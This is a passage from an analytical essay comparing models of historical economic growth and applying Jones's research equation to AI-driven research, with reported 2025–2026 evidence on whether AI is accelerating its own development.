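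Garfinkel also estimated B from the population figures up to 1700, and found a value between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes 0, which would mean exponential growth, and many positive values, which would mean accelerating growth that leads to a singularity. The figures are therefore consistent with either.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defends the accelerating curve, accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too unreliable to use, but replied that leaving them out also removes some of the best evidence against steady acceleration. The remaining data include the centuries since 1500, when records are better and growth clearly sped up. He also considers one random, accelerating process simpler than a model with three separate eras, which needs more adjustable numbers and still fits the period after 1500 badly.

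Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would also look like acceleration while it was happening. Part of the growth after 1500 came from the one-time arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas in the Old World. He also thinks farming and industrial societies grew for different reasons. Farmers cleared land, spread better crops and bred more animals, while industrial societies had fossil fuels, widespread education and organised research.

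Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a sudden break less likely, because many separate changes would tend to average out into a smooth curve. Garfinkel's best reply is that some of the changes triggered others. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that growing trade raised English wages, which made it worth inventing machines to replace workers, and that cheap coal made the machines worth running.

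Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends largely on how much weight one gives to simple models relative to historians' accounts. Holden Karnofsky had used the accelerating curve to argue that this may be humanity's most important century, but in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* he described the past data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit. The calculation above refutes the stronger claim that the data before 1500 establish a hyperbola.

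### Why growth slowed after 1970

In Maddison's figures, world output grew by almost 5% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by about 3% a year for the rest of the century. Kremer's theory can explain this slowdown if one relaxes the assumption that population adjusts instantly. Once technology improves too fast for births to keep up, income per person rises, people have fewer children, and higher output no longer leads to a larger population.

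Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, explains why richer parents choose smaller families. Time spent on children costs them more in lost earnings, fewer children die, and education matters more, so parents put more into each child. For a while, better education makes up for slower population growth by turning more people into potential inventors. But Kenny argues that this gain is also running out in rich countries, because most people there already go to school for many years and researchers need longer to learn what others have discovered.

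Slower population growth can eventually slow technological growth. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, steady technological growth requires the number of inventors to grow at the same percentage rate. With 2% more inventors every year, technology can grow by 2% a year. If the number of inventors stops rising, technology's percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

The American record does not neatly fit this account. Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Ideas from abroad and a rising share of people in research may have made up for the slower population growth. If so, falling birth rates can take a very long time to slow technological progress in a leading country.

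### What each model predicts

The models differ most in how they treat the decades since 1970.

| Source | Explanation of the slowdown | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Richer people have fewer children | Slower population growth as incomes rise |
| Kenny | Fewer new inventors and smaller gains from education | Slower technological progress |
| Johansen and Sornette | The curve is rounding off near its singularity | A new pattern of growth around 2052 |
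| Hanson | None, since his equation has growth still speeding up | A much faster era, probably this century |
| Roodman | A temporary pause or a lasting change | A greater chance of explosive growth or collapse than most economists expect |
| Garfinkel | No long-run acceleration to explain | Less reason to expect explosive growth |

None of these authors expects infinite output, though Roodman thinks the economy could still become enormous. In another simulation, he added natural resources that production uses up. Output exploded as before, but the resources then collapsed, which reduced output to almost nothing. This shows that a model of accelerating growth can also produce an economic collapse, though he doesn't offer it as a forecast.

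Kenny thinks countries could gain more inventors without more births by removing the discrimination that keeps many talented people out of research. Hanson and Roodman both think AI could cause another acceleration, since machines could add to output and ideas without more births.

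## What changes when AI does the research

Kremer's feedback loop between people and ideas broke when richer parents began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can buy chips and run AI researchers on them without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. Whether growth would then accelerate depends largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### Turning computing power into researchers

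Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for each one's productivity. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, in which case doubling their number less than doubles progress. β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

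Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ / A^β. If L stays the same, this rate falls as A rises. Jones concluded that technology had kept growing steadily only because the number of researchers had grown too.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Let A be the efficiency of their software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do, and let C be the computing power available. The research workforce is then L = CA. As Ord shows, putting this into Jones's equation gives

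dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is the general growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is then hyperbolic when λ is greater than β, even without additional chips.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips run twice as many researchers. If β is 0.5, each researcher adds about 71% as much to the growth rate as before, and the growth rate rises by 41%. If β is 1.5, each adds 35% as much, and the growth rate falls by 29%.

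In the model, AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord regards the model as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

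### How quickly ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) measures research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. In the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. By the time of the study, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

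If λ is 1, β equals the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the technology's yearly growth. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while density grew by about 35%, so β is about 0.2. β is about 3.1 for the whole American economy. The two figures are hard to compare because the second is based on total factor productivity (TFP), and raising TFP by 1% is a far greater achievement than raising chip density by 1%. The test of whether λ exceeds β works only when A multiplies the number of researchers one for one, as software efficiency does.

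Fort and colleagues found that firms get more patents from their research than they used to, and they dispute that ideas themselves have become scarcer. But it makes no difference to Jones's equation whether ideas are rarer or each one adds less to growth.

For software, researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. A ratio above 1 means hyperbolic growth. Tadepalli collects the published estimates and adds one based on the cost of running AI models.

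| Field | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

In the last row, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. Most of the ranges include 1, so we can't tell from this evidence whether software research would speed up or slow down if the number of chips stayed fixed.

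All of these estimates also come from years when companies were adding chips rapidly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that better training methods help large models more than small ones. If so, efficiency would improve more slowly once companies stopped scaling up.

Researchers also need chips to run experiments, and experiments took up most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If labour and experiments contribute equally and the number of experiments is fixed, the exponent on L is λ/2, so growth is hyperbolic only if β is less than λ/2. More efficient software may allow more experiments on the same chips, which would weaken this objection. Attempts to measure how far labour can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

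In Tadepalli's own model, an explosion requires two kinds of progress. AI has to become able to do more of the tasks in AI research, or the tasks left to humans will limit overall progress. It also has to need less computing power to run, because a fixed number of chips would otherwise have to cover more and more tasks. He drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Progress on new tasks was fast enough in 85% of the draws and progress on efficiency in 56%, but both were in only 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

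His model leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any human. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) centres on this skill, called research taste. In that model, automated coding matters less and less because researchers still have to wait for experiments. The fastest intelligence explosions occur if research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that its model Claude made them four times as productive, and its models had gained 16 points over the relevant period, which works out to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure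 is probably too high, but they also think each new point now adds more than earlier ones did.

Research may also depend on how varied the researchers' ideas are, which Jones's equation leaves out. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer science papers and treated each new noun that caught on in the abstracts as an idea. New ideas surged after the breakthroughs of 2012 and 2017 and then declined, more steeply the second time. Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, and two completed cycles are little evidence. Still, if a million copies of one AI model think alike, they may duplicate one another's work even more than people do, which would lower λ.

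### Why infinity needs ever shorter generations

Hyperbolic growth follows from Jones's equation partly because the equation raises A to a power. Ord considers another possibility:

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate is now log A, which itself grows exponentially, so A grows double exponentially but never reaches infinity. Ord thinks this equation could apply if each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, because they learn a little from one another.

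A more general obstacle is that feedback takes time. A company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

If technology grows according to dA/dt = A², starting at A = 1, and feedback is instant, A reaches infinity after one year. If each generation instead takes a year and adds A² to the level, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. That growth is extremely fast, but A is finite on every date because a finite number of finite additions can't produce infinity.

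Reaching infinity therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how this could happen. Suppose AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the whole series ends after four years. Ord proves that when generation times shrink this quickly, even adding the same amount each generation reaches infinity.

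Building a chip factory or training a large model will always take some time, so Ord expects generation times to fall towards some minimum. If each generation then improves AI by a constant percentage, growth will become exponential again, at a much faster rate than before, and will level off as AI nears some other limit. Fitting a curve to data from the transition could therefore lead forecasters to predict a singularity that never happens.

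Some measures could reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, if an AI system's reliability rises to 100%, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite. The widely used time horizon of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has a similar weakness. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete 50% of the time. A system with an infinite time horizon on METR's software tasks could still be poor at other work.

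### From AI research to the whole economy

Tom Davidson argued in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that the loop could extend beyond AI companies. In ordinary economic models, an economy can use its output to build more machines but not to add more workers, so extra machines bring diminishing returns. If AI can do all human work, the economy can use its output to add both. Doubling the machines and the AI workers would double output, and the extra ideas would raise it further. Davidson considered it plausible that growth would reach 30% a year by 2100, a rate at which the world economy would double in less than three years.

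The loops can also support one another. Better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, and more chips lead to better AI. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the loops add up, so growth can accelerate even if no loop is strong enough alone. But the economic loops are slower because factories and power stations take time to build.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined the objections to explosive growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). Governments may restrict AI, and land, energy and minerals can't multiply as machines do. Some research needs slow experiments, and people may prefer human teachers or nurses. Erdil and Besiroglu found none of these objections decisive and judged explosive growth plausible if AI can replace most human labour. But they thought nobody should be highly confident of it, because the models leave out so much.

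In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a change in economic statistics. He reasoned that fast-improving computing can speed up overall growth only if its share of the economy grows. When the price of computing halves, its share of spending rises if people buy three times as much, but falls if they buy only one and a half times as much. As the share falls, slower industries increasingly determine overall growth. Nordhaus also checked whether productivity growth was accelerating and whether a growing share of income went to the owners of machines and software.

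Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share of income was rising, as the theory requires, but so slowly that any singularity would be many decades away. Spending on data centres has since risen enormously, so Nordhaus might now find some of his investment measures moving faster. The productivity test would still be negative, because American output per hour is growing at a rate typical of the postwar period.

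Such tests may give little warning. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets much better at coding, mathematics and improving its own software but not at most other work. National statistics would show little of this until AI spread to the rest of the economy.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that sustained, accelerating self-improvement is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence. He doubts it will happen because ideas get harder to find, the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and physical resources run out. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

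The chess example depends on how playing strength is measured. The usual measure is the Elo rating, which Ord notes is logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad's other points are stronger and consistent with the uncertainty about β and about experiments. But he wrote when AI did little research of its own, and some of the evidence he asked for now exists.

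### A century of progress in a decade

Some forecasts measure AI-driven progress by how long it would have taken at the historical pace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could give biologists 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He called this the "compressed 21st century". In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. At that speed, the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

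We can use Jones's equation to estimate how many researchers it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Suppose that without AI, the number of researchers would grow by 4% a year. Over a century, they would do about 1,340 times as much work as today's researchers do in one year. If λ is 1, the level of technology depends only on the total number of years that researchers have worked, whatever the value of β, so doing the same work in a decade would require an average workforce 134 times as large as today's. If λ is 0.5, the workforce would have to be about 1,000 times as large, because so many researchers working at once would often duplicate one another's work.

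AI companies might supply that much labour, but the result would be hard to check. Amodei's unit is the progress that people would have made without AI, which nobody will observe. MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison with the past century is easier to test, but the answer depends on how progress is measured.

| Measure | Change over a century | Pace needed to repeat it in ten years | Recent pace |
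|---|---|---|---|
| American TFP | About 3.5-fold after 1920, at Gordon's rates | 13.5% growth a year | 0.8% in 2025 |
| Computing power per dollar | 250 trillion-fold from 1900 to 2000, by Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every two and a half months | Doubling every sixteen months |
| American infant mortality | A 93% fall from 1922 to 2022 | A 23% fall each year | A fall of less than 1% a year |

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the best single test of MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim because it covers most of the economy. However, it would miss free services and could lag by years. Counting breakthrough patents would be a more direct test, but researchers need ten years of later patents to identify them.

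Amodei's forecast is about medicine, so death rates are a better test of it. He thought AI could cut new cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and health agencies could confirm such a drop. He also suggested that people might live to 150. Nobody could confirm that within ten years, because someone who is 80 at the start would be only 90 at the end. Researchers would have to look instead for a steep fall in the death rate at each age.

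A compressed century does not require continued acceleration. Ord points out that a simple tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that fits years of advances into months or less. Such a speed-up could transform the world without a singularity in the mathematical sense.

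### The evidence from 2026

Many of the best-known figures from 2026 show how much AI does or how fast it works, not whether progress is accelerating. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes that share from the company's securities filing. In the third quarter, each engineer also contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The share measures how far Anthropic has automated one task, and the volume measures the speed of that task. Neither shows how much better the next model will be. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review had become the bottleneck earlier in the year.

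Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of research is more informative. Its staff sorted the company's model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by working time and used ratings from Anthropic's own models to estimate how far AI had automated each. They estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. However, this share can rise without speeding up progress if Claude takes over work that people would have done equally fast.

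Solved mathematical problems are real discoveries, and recency bias can't explain the ones that people listed long before AI could do mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for seven famous problems, and over the next 25 years mathematicians solved one. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled a second, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. In October OpenAI had released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined, which is half of another prize problem. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computer science since 2002.

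These results show that research in mathematics has become much faster. They are weaker evidence that AI itself is improving at an accelerating rate. If many famous problems are about equally hard, an AI system that improves steadily will solve none for years and then several within months.

Forecasting errors show how far progress differed from what people expected. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

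Steady progress can also surprise people who expected a slowdown, so these errors don't measure acceleration. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for the year before, 2025, were mostly close. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. This contrast is more suggestive, because acceleration would produce forecasts that were about right for one year and far too low for the next, although different people made the two sets of forecasts.

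Capability trends are the most direct measure, because they show whether a rate has changed. The Epoch index rises by about 15 points whenever companies use ten times as much computing power to train a model. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produces a straight line on the index, and a line that gets steeper means faster than exponential progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the change in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up that year, by 40%. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length, and AI still did little AI research at the time.

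A second change may have begun at Anthropic. In the spring of 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. The strongest evidence was the score of a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which an unusually large training run could have explained. The size of the speedup also depended on which model was chosen as the start of the new trend. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic's figures showed progress 1.86 times as fast as before if the trend began with one model, but 4.28 times as fast if it began with the next.

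Outside researchers from METR then spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, using the company's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Other reasonable analyses put the pace at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

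METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up its own development, but outsiders can't fully check it. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative.

Anthropic had earlier estimated that its staff would need to become about ten times as productive for overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* replied that speeding up their work about fivefold would be enough. If METR is right, progress doubled within months of that exchange, which suggests Redwood's figure was more accurate than Anthropic's.

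Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is that AI causes progress to reach twice its fastest earlier rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that the company has already crossed it. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

One doubling of the pace can't show whether the acceleration will compound. Double exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and a single step up to faster exponential growth could all look like this at first. Some of the increase may also be impossible to repeat. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so a company that already uses a tenth of its research computing for AI coders can increase that share at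 most tenfold. After that, it needs more chips or more efficient software.
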